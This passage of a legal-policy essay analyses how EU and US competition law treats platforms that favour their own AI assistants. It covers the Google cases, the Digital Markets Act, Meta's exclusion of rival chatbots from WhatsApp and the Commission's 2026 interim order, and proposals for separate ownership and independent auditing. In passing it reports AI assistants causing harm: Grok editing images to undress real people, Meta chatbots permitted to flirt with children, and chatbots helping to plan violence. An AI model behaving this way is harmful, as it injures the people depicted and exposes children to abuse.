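When a platform keeps rivals out altogether, the legal analysis starts from a dispute about Austrian newspapers. The publisher Mediaprint, whose two dailies had 46.8 percent of national circulation, ran the country's only nationwide home-delivery service. Oscar Bronner, whose paper *Der Standard* had 3.6 percent, wanted to pay Mediaprint to deliver it too, but Mediaprint refused.

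The Court of Justice sided with Mediaprint in *Oscar Bronner* (1998) and set a strict test. A refusal to supply a service is an abuse only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company requesting the service, if it has no objective justification, and if the service is indispensable because no actual or potential substitute exists. Bronner could distribute its newspaper by post and through shops and kiosks. To prove that no substitute was possible, it would have had to show that a second delivery network was uneconomic even for a publisher about as large as Mediaprint, not just that a small newspaper couldn't afford one.

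The test is this strict because the remedy forces a company to do business with a competitor and share something it built for itself. Google tried to use the test in the Shopping case, arguing that its rivals were really demanding access to its boxes. The Court disagreed because Google had already let the rivals into its results pages, and the dispute was about how it treated them there.

The Court relaxed the test for digital platforms in February 2025. Enel, an Italian energy company, had an app called JuicePass for finding and booking charging stations. It asked Google to make the app work on Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and the Italian competition authority fined it more than €102 million. JuicePass could exist without Android Auto, so Enel would probably have lost under the Bronner test. But the Court of Justice's *A refusal by an undertaking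 in a dominant position* (2025) holds that a refusal can be abusive if the company developed the platform for others to use as well and access would make the app more attractive. Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) contrasts Google with Mediaprint, which had built its delivery network for its own use.

Refusing a rival access can be harmful even if the rival keeps growing without it. That weakens the argument that ChatGPT is too successful to need protection.

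| Route | What the company does | What the authority must show, besides dominance | How it might apply to built-in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Admits rivals but ranks or displays them worse | Circumstances that take the favouring outside ordinary competition, and possible harm to competition | A search engine puts its own chatbot above others |
| Tying | Attaches a second product to a dominant one | Two separate products, no real choice, and possible exclusion of rivals | A social network places its assistant in every user's app |
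| Refusal, own infrastructure | Keeps rivals off something it built for itself | Indispensability and the likely end of all competition from the rival | A developer won't share its private computing systems |
| Refusal, open platform | Keeps a rival off a platform it built for others too | That access makes the rival's product more attractive, and possible harm to competition | A messaging service open to businesses shuts out rival chatbots |

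Meta's treatment of rival chatbots on WhatsApp raises the last of these problems.

### The Digital Markets Act

All these routes require the authority to prove dominance and then argue about effects on competition. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) instead sets rules in advance. The Commission designates a large company as a "gatekeeper" for particular services, and the company must follow the rules whether or not anyone has shown that it harmed competition. The Commission designated Google's parent, Alphabet, in September 2023 for eight services, including Google Search, YouTube, Android and Chrome. Alphabet had to comply from 7 March 2024.

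Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own services and products more favourably than similar ones from other companies. The ban covers preference "through legal, commercial or technical means", according to a recital that the European Commission quoted when it opened a case against Google in March 2024. The Commission found in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) that Google Search had broken the rule, and fined Alphabet €460 million. The decision came 28 months after the case opened, while the Shopping case had taken more than six and a half years to reach the same stage.

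The finding covers nine services, from flight and hotel comparison to a solitaire game, as Rijo (2026) details in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*. For each of them, the Commission had to establish three things:

- Google offers a service distinct from, or additional to, its search engine and shows it in or beside the results.
- Other companies offer similar services, which Google also ranks there.
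- Google treats its own service better.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "distinct". The DMA defines a search engine much as the DSA does, as a service that can, in principle, search all websites. The Commission treats a unit on the results page as a separate service if people can use it to compare offers and start a purchase, or to do something other than search, such as translate a phrase. It also treats a unit as separate if Google fills it from a pre-selected pool of sources. Google's sports panel relies mostly on licensed data, so it counts as a separate service even though people use it to look up scores.

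### Whether Article 6(5) covers a chatbot

The DMA lists virtual assistants among the services for which the Commission can designate a gatekeeper, but none of Alphabet's eight designated services is an assistant. Article 6(5) could still apply if Google Search ranked Gemini above a rival chatbot without good reason, because only the platform that does the ranking has to be designated, not the product it favours.

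Google's AI Overviews are a harder case. Google can argue that a summary of web pages is another way of presenting them. The Commission has made this argument easier by designating ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA, because if a chatbot that summarises the web is a search engine, Google's summaries look like part of one.

However, a chatbot that drafts a letter or writes computer code, much like the translation tool, does something other than search. An answer drawn mainly from licensed material might also fail the European Commission's test about sources. AI Mode, which lets people converse with Google's search engine, therefore seems more likely to count as a distinct service than a short summary does. The July decision made no finding on either product. The Commission noted that Google had proposed ways of applying the decision's principles to both, and said talks would continue.

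Article 6(5) also covers the prominence that a designated social network gives to products, but the Commission's test in the Google case depends on rivals being present. If Facebook offers Meta AI and no other chatbot, it has no rival to rank lower. A platform that excludes every rival may therefore be safer under this article than one that admits them and treats them badly, although exclusion could still be an abuse under ordinary competition law.

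The law against favouring one's own services is even harder to apply to Grok on X. In October 2024 the Commission decided not to designate X's social network under the DMA, after concluding that it was not an important gateway between businesses and consumers. An ordinary competition case would require proof that X is dominant, which would be difficult because its network is much smaller than Meta's. X is therefore largely free to favour Grok, the built-in AI that has caused the most alarm.

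### Publishers, YouTube and the raw material of AI

On 9 December 2025 the Commission opened an ordinary competition case into Google's use of content for AI. PPC Land's *EU regulators identify gatekeepers AI advantages in data and infrastructure access* reports that the Commission is investigating whether Google imposed unfair terms on publishers and video creators while giving itself privileged access to their work. One suspicion is that Google used publishers' articles in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them properly. A newspaper that depends on Google for readers can't easily object if keeping its articles out of the summaries means disappearing from the search results.

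The part about YouTube is closer to the situation on social platforms. People who upload videos to YouTube must let Google use those videos, including to train AI, while YouTube's terms bar rival AI developers from doing the same. SpaceX describes Grok's access to posts on X as a proprietary advantage. A company that isn't dominant may generally keep such an advantage to itself, so a finding against YouTube would not automatically apply to X.

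Google has since let publishers opt out of its AI search features. In September 2026 the Commission asked publishers in a questionnaire whether they planned to do so (The News International, 2026, *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*). An opt-out is of little use to publishers if they expect to lose readers by choosing it. In October, five French publishers' groups submitted evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The case was still open then, and the Commission had made no finding. The maximum fine is 10 percent of Google's worldwide annual revenue.

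### Rival assistants on Android, and Gemini in the United States

The DMA also obliges Google to let other companies' products work with Android's features and to share search data. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission adopted two binding decisions on how Google must do this. The decisions are not findings that Google broke the law, and the Commission noted that proceedings of this kind cannot lead to a fine.

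The Android decision concerns access that Google's own assistant already has. Users will be able to start a rival assistant by voice, much as "Hey Google" starts Google's, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Google must act on EU DMA guidance*. This matters because a driver or someone with wet hands will use whichever assistant answers. The other decision makes chatbots with search functions eligible for anonymised data from Google Search. Google must share the same data that it collects to improve its own search services, according to SCL's *European Commission provides binding guidance to Google under DSA* (the title should refer to the DMA).

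A US court case about web search led to limits on how Google can distribute its Gemini app. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely through contracts that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers. In September 2025, he prohibited exclusive contracts for distributing Google Search, Chrome and the Gemini app, because he did not want Google to repeat with chatbots what it had done with search. Google may still pay phone makers to install Gemini if they remain free to install competitors. Mehta refused to order a sale of Chrome. Both Google and the Justice Department appealed in early 2026.

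The American remedy leaves Google free to build Gemini into its own products. The European decision goes further in one respect, requiring Google to open features of Android to rival assistants.

### The defence that integration improves the product

Google said that it had introduced the shopping boxes to give people better results, and that it could not show other companies' results as reliably. Both points have some merit, since seeing prices immediately saves shoppers a click and outdated offers don't help anyone. But the General Court found that the improvements did not outweigh the harm to competition, and the Court of Justice would not reopen that assessment on appeal. The Commission had allowed Google to keep the boxes if it selected and displayed its rivals' results by the same methods as its own.

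A company therefore has to justify the unequal treatment, and showing that the feature is useful is not enough. An assistant that reads a thread and answers inside it is more convenient than one in a separate app. This is a good reason to build an assistant into a social network, but it does not explain why only the network's owner may supply it.

The company also has to produce evidence for its defence. In the Android case, Google argued that people used its apps because they were better. The Court replied that Google had not shown that quality or preference alone explained users' behaviour. Batchelor and colleagues add that Google could have tried to justify its contracts by showing that they benefited competition, for instance by keeping Android free for phone makers, but the General Court had found its evidence insufficient.

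Security is a more promising defence. Under the Android Auto judgment, a dominant company may refuse to connect an app if the connection would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or is technically impossible. If the connection simply hasn't been built yet, the company must build it within a reasonable time and may charge an appropriate fee. A social network could plausibly argue that an outside chatbot would leak private messages or flood users with spam. It would have to prove this about the particular connection, and its case would be stronger if its own chatbot posed less of a risk.

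The DMA contains no general defence based on product improvement, because lawmakers wanted to avoid another 14-year dispute over whether a box on the search page helps shoppers. The rule may therefore occasionally make search less convenient, in return for competition whose benefits take longer to appear.

### What the rules protect

When the Commission fined Meta over Marketplace, the company said it would appeal and argued that competition law should protect "the competitive process and consumers", not established businesses facing innovation, according to Retail Systems' *EU fines Meta €797.72m over Facebook Marketplace trading conditions*. The Court of Justice holds much the same view of the law's purpose. In practice, the rules protect rivals' chance to compete, so that users have a choice.

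Rules against favouring one's own services do not require those services to be safe. A search engine could comply with Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act by ranking ten chatbots fairly, even if all ten would edit photographs to undress the people in them, and could break the rule by favouring its own safe chatbot. Dissatisfied users can leave, which puts some pressure on companies to improve, but the women whose pictures Grok altered had not chosen it, and the people who had were getting what they asked for.

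## Meta AI on WhatsApp

In March 2025 Meta began adding its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Europe. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance* describes how users could start a chat with the assistant from several places in the app. They could also use WhatsApp to message rival assistants, such as ChatGPT and Perplexity. Seven months later Meta decided to ban those rivals, and competition authorities in Europe and South America intervened to keep WhatsApp open to them.

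### The ban

Rival assistants reached WhatsApp's users through the WhatsApp Business API, an interface that connects a company's computers to the app. Travel agencies use it to answer customers, and an AI developer could use it in much the same way, with its model writing the replies. Until 15 October 2025, Meta's terms for businesses did not limit general-purpose assistants.

That day Meta introduced new terms that prohibited AI developers from offering such assistants through the interface. The ban took effect on 15 January 2026 and shut companies such as OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft out of an app with 3 billion users, according to PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly* (2026). Businesses could still use AI to serve their own customers, so an airline could keep its booking bot. In most of the world, Meta AI became the only general-purpose assistant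 on WhatsApp.

Dataconomy reports that Meta's explanation was that AI chatbots put a strain on its systems that it had not designed the interface to handle. This is plausible, since someone might send an airline two messages a year but send an AI assistant fifty in an evening.

### Italy moved first

When Meta announced the ban, the Italian Competition Authority was already investigating the company, originally over whether it had illegally tied Meta AI to WhatsApp by showing the assistant to everyone who used the app. Before the ban, Wolters Kluwer's *Did Meta Tie its AI Assistant to WhatsApp?* predicted that Meta probably could not refuse rival assistants, because it had built the business interface for other companies to use.

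The Italian authority widened its case to include the new terms, and in December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend them. Meta exempted Italy from the ban. CADE, Brazil's competition authority, took a similar step, and Meta exempted Brazil on the day the ban took effect, according to 9to5Mac.

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December 2025. Complaints had come from The Interaction Company of California, which makes the assistant Poke, from the French start-up Agentik and from a Spanish rival, GDN Online reports. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's head of competition policy, said the same day that she was considering interim measures "to ensure that this could not blow up", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Risks Temporary Ban on WhatsApp AI Plan Amid EU Probe* (2025). An authority can impose these temporary orders before its investigation ends to prevent harm it could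 not undo later.

The Commission took another six months to impose interim measures. Rogers and Fila, two competition lawyers, argue in *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* that the Commission now acts more slowly than several national authorities, largely because people think the legal threshold is hard to meet. The Italian order supports their point about speed, though it protected only users in Italy.

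### A fee in place of the ban

On 9 February 2026 the Commission formally warned Meta that it might impose interim measures. On 4 March, Meta agreed to readmit rival assistants across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), but for a fee.

Meta charged rival developers for every message their assistants sent. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) gives the example of a user who sends one prompt and receives three messages in reply over five minutes, for which the developer pays three times. A developer whose assistant texts in short bursts, as people do, would therefore pay more than one whose assistant sends a single long answer.

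Developers reported that their costs rose 85-fold, from $0.13 to $11.04 per user, according to ConductAtlas (2026). They had an incentive to make the fee look bad, but a company that gives its assistant away would struggle to afford even a fraction of that increase. Marvin von Hagen, who runs The Interaction Company, told Reuters that the pricing made it as impossible to operate on WhatsApp as the ban had (eWeek, *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe*).

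The Commission took the same view, telling Meta on 15 April that the fee seemed to have the same effect as the ban and that it intended to order free access. It also extended its case to Italy and heard Meta's arguments in person on 5 May, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*. A week later Meta offered rivals a free month, and from 13 May it stopped charging them in Europe. But the fee might return in June, so a developer could hardly rely on the offer to rebuild a service.

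### The order of 9 June 2026

The European Commission ordered Meta to readmit rival assistants within five working days on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, when access was free, according to its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order lasts until the Commission decides the case or, at the latest, until June 2029. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its yearly turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover.

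To impose interim measures, the Commission must show that a company appears "at first sight" to have broken competition law and that waiting would risk serious and irreparable harm to competition. A final decision requires a higher standard of proof, and the Commission has not yet found that Meta broke the law.

The Commission concluded that WhatsApp had apparently dominated the European market for consumer messaging apps since at least January 2023. It treated the October ban as a refusal of access to infrastructure that Meta had built for other companies and had previously let them use. That description closely follows the Android Auto judgment, under which a dominant company may have to admit rivals to an open platform even if those rivals could survive without it.

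The argument about harm depends on timing. The market for AI assistants is young, and small companies can still challenge large ones. If most people settled on Meta AI during the investigation, its rivals might no longer exist by the time a ruling reopened WhatsApp to them several years later. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, said the market could have "tipped", as other digital markets had, by the time the case was over. The comparison sites in the Google Shopping case were probably harmed by a similar delay.

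The WhatsApp order is the Commission's second of this kind under the current rules, which date from 2004. The first, against the chipmaker Broadcom, came in 2019, the year Ribera gave. Some reports got this history wrong. Europe Sun's *Meta told to give competing AI chatbots WhatsApp access* called the WhatsApp order the first in 17 years, probably because the Commission's own press release dates the Broadcom order to 2009.

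### Meta's three arguments

The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. In it, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

The first argument is Meta's best. ChatGPT became very popular in Europe through its own app and website, so WhatsApp is plainly not the only way to find users. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* expects the final decision to depend on whether access is indispensable or just attractive, and on whether losing it eliminates effective competition. Meta has a good chance of winning if the EU courts apply that test, but the Android Auto judgment relaxed it for open platforms. The Commission calls WhatsApp a "key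 entry point", which may be enough under the relaxed test. Smaller assistants such as Poke and the Spanish company Luzia probably need that entry point more than ChatGPT does.

Meta's own conduct weakened its second argument. It had carried rivals' traffic until January, and in March it offered to carry it again for a fee. If its systems could not cope, a fee would help only by driving away some of the traffic or paying for more capacity. Either is possible, and demand for AI assistants may have been growing faster than Meta expected. Ribera answered that the order requires no new engineering because Meta only has to return to what it was doing before. That is a fair answer for traffic at 2025 levels, but less clearly so if traffic has grown by 2029.

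Ribera said the fee was so high that rivals could not sustain it, which left Meta AI as the only assistant in practice. She did not say what a sustainable fee would be. In *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action against Meta*, Poke's maker told Ferrari and Crofts (2026) that it would accept "reasonable" charges and preferred to pay per user, not per message. The Android Auto judgment lets a dominant company charge an appropriate fee for access, so the Commission's final decision could allow a lower fee.

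### Free access for OpenAI

Meta also objects that the order lets "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free. It calls this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

This complaint was weaker than it sounds when Meta made it in June. The order concerns service messages, the replies a company sends after a user writes to it, and Meta apparently wasn't charging other businesses for those at the time. It resumed charging them on 1 October, so a hotel in Lisbon now pays to tell a guest when breakfast is served, while OpenAI pays nothing to tell the same guest which museums are open. Meta created this difference by bringing back the charge, but the difference is hard to defend if it lasts until 2029.

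The order benefits both AI start-ups, which Ribera emphasised, noting that Europe has about 6,700, and large developers such as OpenAI, which Meta emphasised. The Commission could have ordered free access for small developers only, but it would then have had to decide which companies count as small in an industry where a start-up can grow very large within a year. Half of the companies that complained were American, so the order is not simply a favour to European firms.

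### Compliance, appeal and other countries

Two days after the order, Poke announced its return to WhatsApp in Europe. Meta's pricing page, updated in mid-October, still showed free access for rivals throughout the European Economic Area. Meta also states there that it permits general-purpose assistants only where the law requires it to, so users' options depend on where they live.

| Users in | Rival assistants | Charge to rivals for each service message |
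|---|---|---|
| European Economic Area except Italy | Back since March 2026 | From 11 March to 12 May 2026; free since then |
| Italy | Exempt from the ban | From 16 February to 12 May 2026; free since then |
| Brazil | Allowed | Since 11 March 2026 |
| Türkiye | Allowed since 15 October 2026 | Free |
| Other countries, including Britain and the US | Banned | Not applicable |

Brazil can help test the Commission's argument that a fee is as bad as a ban, because Meta still charges rivals there. The argument will be harder to maintain if those rivals build up a sizeable audience on WhatsApp in Brazil, and will look stronger if they stay away. The comparison would be rough, since Meta's rates vary by country.

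Meta appealed to the General Court in August 2026, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. An appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission order, so Meta must comply unless the court suspends it. In 2001, under the older rules, the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health, a company that sells data about medicines. The court suspended them within months because it had serious doubts about the Commission's legal reasoning and thought the harm could be repaired. The Commission eventually withdrew the measures. Meta could likewise argue that the market for assistants is not about to tip, and cite ChatGPT's success as evidence.

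The whole dispute falls under ordinary competition law. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* notes that the Commission did not use the Digital Markets Act, although it has designated Meta as a gatekeeper for WhatsApp. Hausfeld suggests that the apparent seriousness of the conduct and the need for speed may explain the choice. ConductAtlas nonetheless credits Meta's retreat to the Act.

### What the order leaves unequal

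Rival assistants are back on WhatsApp, but not on equal terms with Meta AI. Meta AI is built into the app, while users have to contact a rival as they would a business. Rivals can also send service messages only within 24 hours of a user's last message. If a user asks a rival on Monday for a reminder on Thursday, the assistant can't send it as a service message unless the user writes again in the 24 hours before it is due.

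The order doesn't affect these advantages, because it only restores the position before October 2025. People who don't look for another assistant will still come across Meta's first. Whether Meta may give its own assistant a better place in the app is closer to the tying question that the Italian case began with.

### Whether rivals improve moderation

Competition authorities want to protect rivals' access to users. This access may also help independent moderation, since it lets users leave a badly run assistant, and a company that can easily lose users has more reason to fix its mistakes. Someone who read in August 2025 that Meta's rules had allowed its chatbots to flirt with children could have immediately switched to another assistant on WhatsApp, without persuading anyone else to change apps. Between January and March 2026, a user in Germany could switch only by leaving WhatsApp.

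Access also makes assistants easier to compare, because those made by WhatsApp's owner and those made by outsiders now operate inside the same app in Europe. A researcher could ask each the same questions, and the platform and its audience would account for less of the difference in answers than if the researcher compared Grok on X with My AI on Snapchat. The results would be close to the evidence needed to tell whether common ownership weakens the checks on AI. Researchers can already test most of them in the assistants' own apps, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did with ten chatbots, but a developer may set up its WhatsApp version differently.

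The Center's results also suggest that a wider choice of assistants would not necessarily make users safer. Perplexity, one of the rivals that the ban shut out, did even worse than Meta AI, so a user who switched to it would have been no safer. People do not choose an assistant mainly for its refusals, and some will prefer whichever one refuses least. A developer that wants to take users from Meta might make its assistant refuse less to attract them.

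Choice also does little to protect a teenager who enjoys a flirtatious chatbot and won't leave it for a stricter one. Meta's self-harm alerts to parents cover conversations with its own AI. If the teenager talks to an outside assistant on WhatsApp, the parents depend on whatever that developer provides.

Meta can cut off an outside assistant that its developer fails to repair, a second check that Meta AI lacks. But Meta gains whenever a rival disappears from WhatsApp, so it has a commercial reason to be strict with other companies' assistants and lenient with its own. This makes it a poor judge of either.

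### What Meta can do about an unsafe chatbot

The Commission's announcement sets no safety standard for assistants and makes no exception for dangerous ones. Ribera said that access would be open to assistants "large and small", including ones still in development. Meta's right to act against an unsafe chatbot therefore depends mostly on the old terms that the order restores.

Those terms applied to everyone who used the business interface and did not single out general-purpose assistants. The order protects rivals only from being excluded because they are AI assistants, so Meta should still be able to enforce the terms against an assistant that breaks them, just as it could against a travel agency that sent fraudulent offers.

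The order is harder to apply to new rules. Suppose a scandal in 2027 persuades Meta to require every assistant on WhatsApp to pass a test on self-harm before it can talk to teenagers. The old terms contained no restriction aimed at AI assistants, so a rival could complain that Meta was adding a condition the order forbids. Meta could reply that the rule protects users and doesn't affect competition. The Commission would have to decide, and Meta might prefer to ask it first because the possible fines are large. An order meant to stop Meta from changing its terms to hurt rivals may therefore also delay changes that would protect children.

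The Commission has good reason to be suspicious of such rules. Meta tried a ban and then a prohibitive fee within five months, and a safety test that only Meta AI could pass would have the same effect. Meta defended the ban on technical rather than safety grounds, so the Commission has not yet had to address a serious safety argument. A dominant company may refuse a connection that endangers its platform's security or integrity. It is unclear whether an assistant that gives a teenager harmful advice does that, since WhatsApp itself would still work.

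Meta could make its case much stronger by applying any new test to Meta AI as well, which Google failed to do with its own shopping service. A rule that removed assistants for helping to plan violence would have removed Perplexity in late 2025 and, according to the Center's figures, Meta AI too.

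## Proposals to separate oversight of the model from ownership of the platform

Meta sets the rules for AI assistants on WhatsApp and also makes one of those assistants. Some legal scholars would end such conflicts by barring companies from being in both businesses. Milder proposals would let the owner keep the platform but change who manages it, who audits or tests the AI, or who filters what users see.

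### Forbidding common ownership

Structural separation is a rule that forbids a company from owning two linked businesses. Its best-known recent advocate is Lina Khan, an American legal scholar who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission. In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, Khan (2019) argues that a company that sells its own products on a dominant platform it owns has a conflict of interest, because it competes with businesses that depend on the platform for customers and can use its control of the platform to hold them back.

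American lawmakers have dealt with this conflict before. In 1906 Congress banned railroads from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because a railroad that owned coal mines could leave rival mines short of wagons. Khan traces the history of such rules and finds that they had purposes besides fair competition, including resilient systems, diverse media and ease of administration.

The best argument for separating AI developers from social platforms is that it would be easier to administer. If the law forbids X from owning an AI developer, a regulator has to check ownership, which rarely changes, instead of checking each new launch, as the European Commission is now trying to do with Grok. Separation also matters for media diversity, because X's owner controls both what Grok tells people about the news and how widely its answers circulate.

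Two other American scholars have applied similar ideas to AI. *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023) warns that concentration in the industry can harm users, national security and innovation. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) treats the industry as a stack of layers and finds concentration within and across them. SpaceX is an extreme example, because it has its own computing capacity, model, chatbot and social network. A separation rule would have to specify which of these the company could keep together.

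A strict separation rule would have forced Musk to choose between X and xAI before the first Grok appeared in 2023. It would have had to cover controlling owners as well as companies, since X and xAI were formally separate at first. X could then have rented a model from a supplier with its own reputation to protect. That supplier might have refused to let users undress strangers in images posted to public threads, or cut X off in the first days of January.

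But X would not have needed a supplier of that kind. Several developers publish capable models that anyone can download, and once a platform runs a copy on its own computers, the developer can't easily withdraw it. X and the developer would then have different owners, but X would still face no outside check on its image generator.

Khan's argument also concerns dominant platforms, and X probably isn't one. A law based on it might break up Meta but not X. Lawmakers could instead use the DSA's threshold of 45 million users, which would include X, but they would then need to justify the break-up by the risk of harm to users rather than by market power.

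Opponents of separation say that it would remove the benefits of integration along with the conflict of interest. A company that owns both the model and the platform can retrain the model as soon as its moderators find a fault. Supporters can reply that a contract could require a supplier to fix faults by a deadline, and that a platform with several possible suppliers could enforce it by threatening to switch. More companies can supply good models than once seemed likely. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* describes how DeepSeek, a small Chinese firm, matched or beat the American giants with a fraction of their resources.

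The reply is fairly convincing for chatbots, which Snapchat already runs on other companies' models, but much less so for ranking systems, which few platforms buy. Courts are also reluctant to break companies up, as Judge Mehta's refusal to make Google sell Chrome suggests. A general ban on common ownership would almost certainly require a new law.

### Separate management, as at TikTok

Functional separation leaves ownership unchanged but requires separate management, staff, data or decisions. TikTok's American joint venture is the closest working example, though it goes further because the owners also changed. ByteDance set it up to meet American demands that it sell the platform or face a nationwide ban. Fortune (2026) notes that the result closely resembles a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

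The American cloud computing company Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX each hold 15 percent of the venture. According to eMarketer, affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold just over 30 percent and ByteDance itself 19.9 percent. Most of the seven board members are US-based investors, but TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, has a seat.

Axios' *Scoop* (2025) describes an internal memo in which Chew set out the venture's responsibilities. Asia Tech Review's *TikTok US deal looks like a major win for ByteDance* covers what the Chinese company keeps. The two accounts, with Fortune's and eMarketer's, give roughly this division:

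| Task in the United States | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Storing users' data | Oracle, on behalf of the venture |
| Owning the ranking algorithm's source code | ByteDance, which licenses the algorithm to the venture |
| Retraining the algorithm | The venture, using American users' data |
| Inspecting the app's code | The venture |
| Deciding moderation policy | The venture |
| Running online shopping | ByteDance |

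*TikTok's Prized Algorithm to Remain Under ByteDance Control* reported at the time that it was unclear who owned the algorithm even after ByteDance signed the agreements. A licence lets the venture use the algorithm, but the venture may still depend on ByteDance for major improvements.

The purpose of the venture was national security. Its announcement, published by Silver Lake, describes a program to protect American users' data, apps and algorithm. Retraining the algorithm suits that purpose because, if someone had trained it to favour the Chinese government's opinions, training it again on American viewing habits might remove much of the bias. Retraining would do far less for a teenager whose feed fills up with videos about sadness, because American teenagers' viewing would probably train the algorithm to recommend the same kind of videos.

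The venture isn't an independent check on TikTok's ranking system either, since it earns money when people keep watching. Oracle has a similar conflict because it helps secure the system and also owns part of the business.

There is little evidence yet of how well the arrangement works. By July 2026, government lawyers had concluded that the Trump administration could use TikTok again. ByteDance still holds a 19.9 percent stake, and Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocks the lawyers' reasoning as a claim that "owned" no longer means "owned". Techdirt also accuses Trump of effectively giving control of the platform to his friends. If that is true, the new owners may have their own political reasons to influence the feed. The lawyers' opinion settles how the government will treat ByteDance's stake, but it provides no evidence about what the algorithm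 shows people or how well the moderators do their job.

Under a similar arrangement, X would have its own board and a licence to use Grok, with the right to inspect each new version and refuse it. X's safety teams, which had warned management about the AI tools, could then have blocked the image editor until xAI fixed it.

Separate management would work only if staff could block a launch without risking their jobs. Musk would still own both companies, and directors who owe him their seats could replace a head of safety who blocked too many launches. Lawmakers could help protect the head of safety with a fixed term, a guaranteed budget, and a rule that a regulator must consent to any dismissal. TikTok's American investors needed no such protection from ByteDance because they hold far more of the venture than it does. Separate management at X without a change of ownership would be a much weaker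 version of the TikTok model.

### Auditors whom the platform does not choose

The next proposal would leave X's owner and managers in place but take away their choice of auditor. Under the DSA, the platform chooses and pays the firm that audits it. The best evidence on what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

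Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants that are likely to pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the plant's pollution and reports to both the plant and the regulator. Some of the rules were stricter than the DSA's. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, whereas the DSA allows ten, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the plants in the study hired and paid the private firms that audited them, and the price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors had presumably not taken them.

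The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to this kind of audit. The researchers put half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four changes:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The plants did not know when it would come.
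4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how accurate these back-checks showed the readings to be.

The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. The researchers checked a sample of those auditors' readings and found that 29 percent falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often only just within it. Duflo and colleagues' summary of the study reports that, for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, the auditors had found 7 percent of plants over the limit, when 59 percent were.

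Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some of them worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly on the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the change in incentives, not from better auditors.

Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

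The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of random assignment. They have some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

The conflict of interest is similar. X rejected the risk recommendations of its first DSA auditor, FTI, and then replaced the firm. If the Commission had assigned FTI to X for three years, FTI would have audited X again in 2025, when X still had not mentioned Grok in a risk report. FTI could have objected to the omission four months before the image editor appeared.

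But FTI might also have given no conclusion. BDO, the firm that replaced it, gave none on the risk duties, and an auditor assigned by lottery could do the same. The Commission would have to require a conclusion as well as choose the firm, and then act if the conclusion was negative. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, while X could decline an auditor's recommendations by giving its reasons.

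Back-checks are harder to adapt to risk assessments. A second laboratory can measure the smoke from a chimney, but two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether a new feature has a "critical impact". The method suits narrower claims about what an AI system does. Suppose an auditor enters 1,000 prompts asking Grok to undress real people and reports that it refuses 95 percent of them. A laboratory could repeat 200 of them at random. If the auditor's figure is right, the laboratory's result should nearly always fall between about 92 and 98 percent. A result of 80 percent would mean the auditor had made a serious mistake or xAI had changed Grok in the meantime. To tell which, the auditor would need to keep a working copy of the version it tested.

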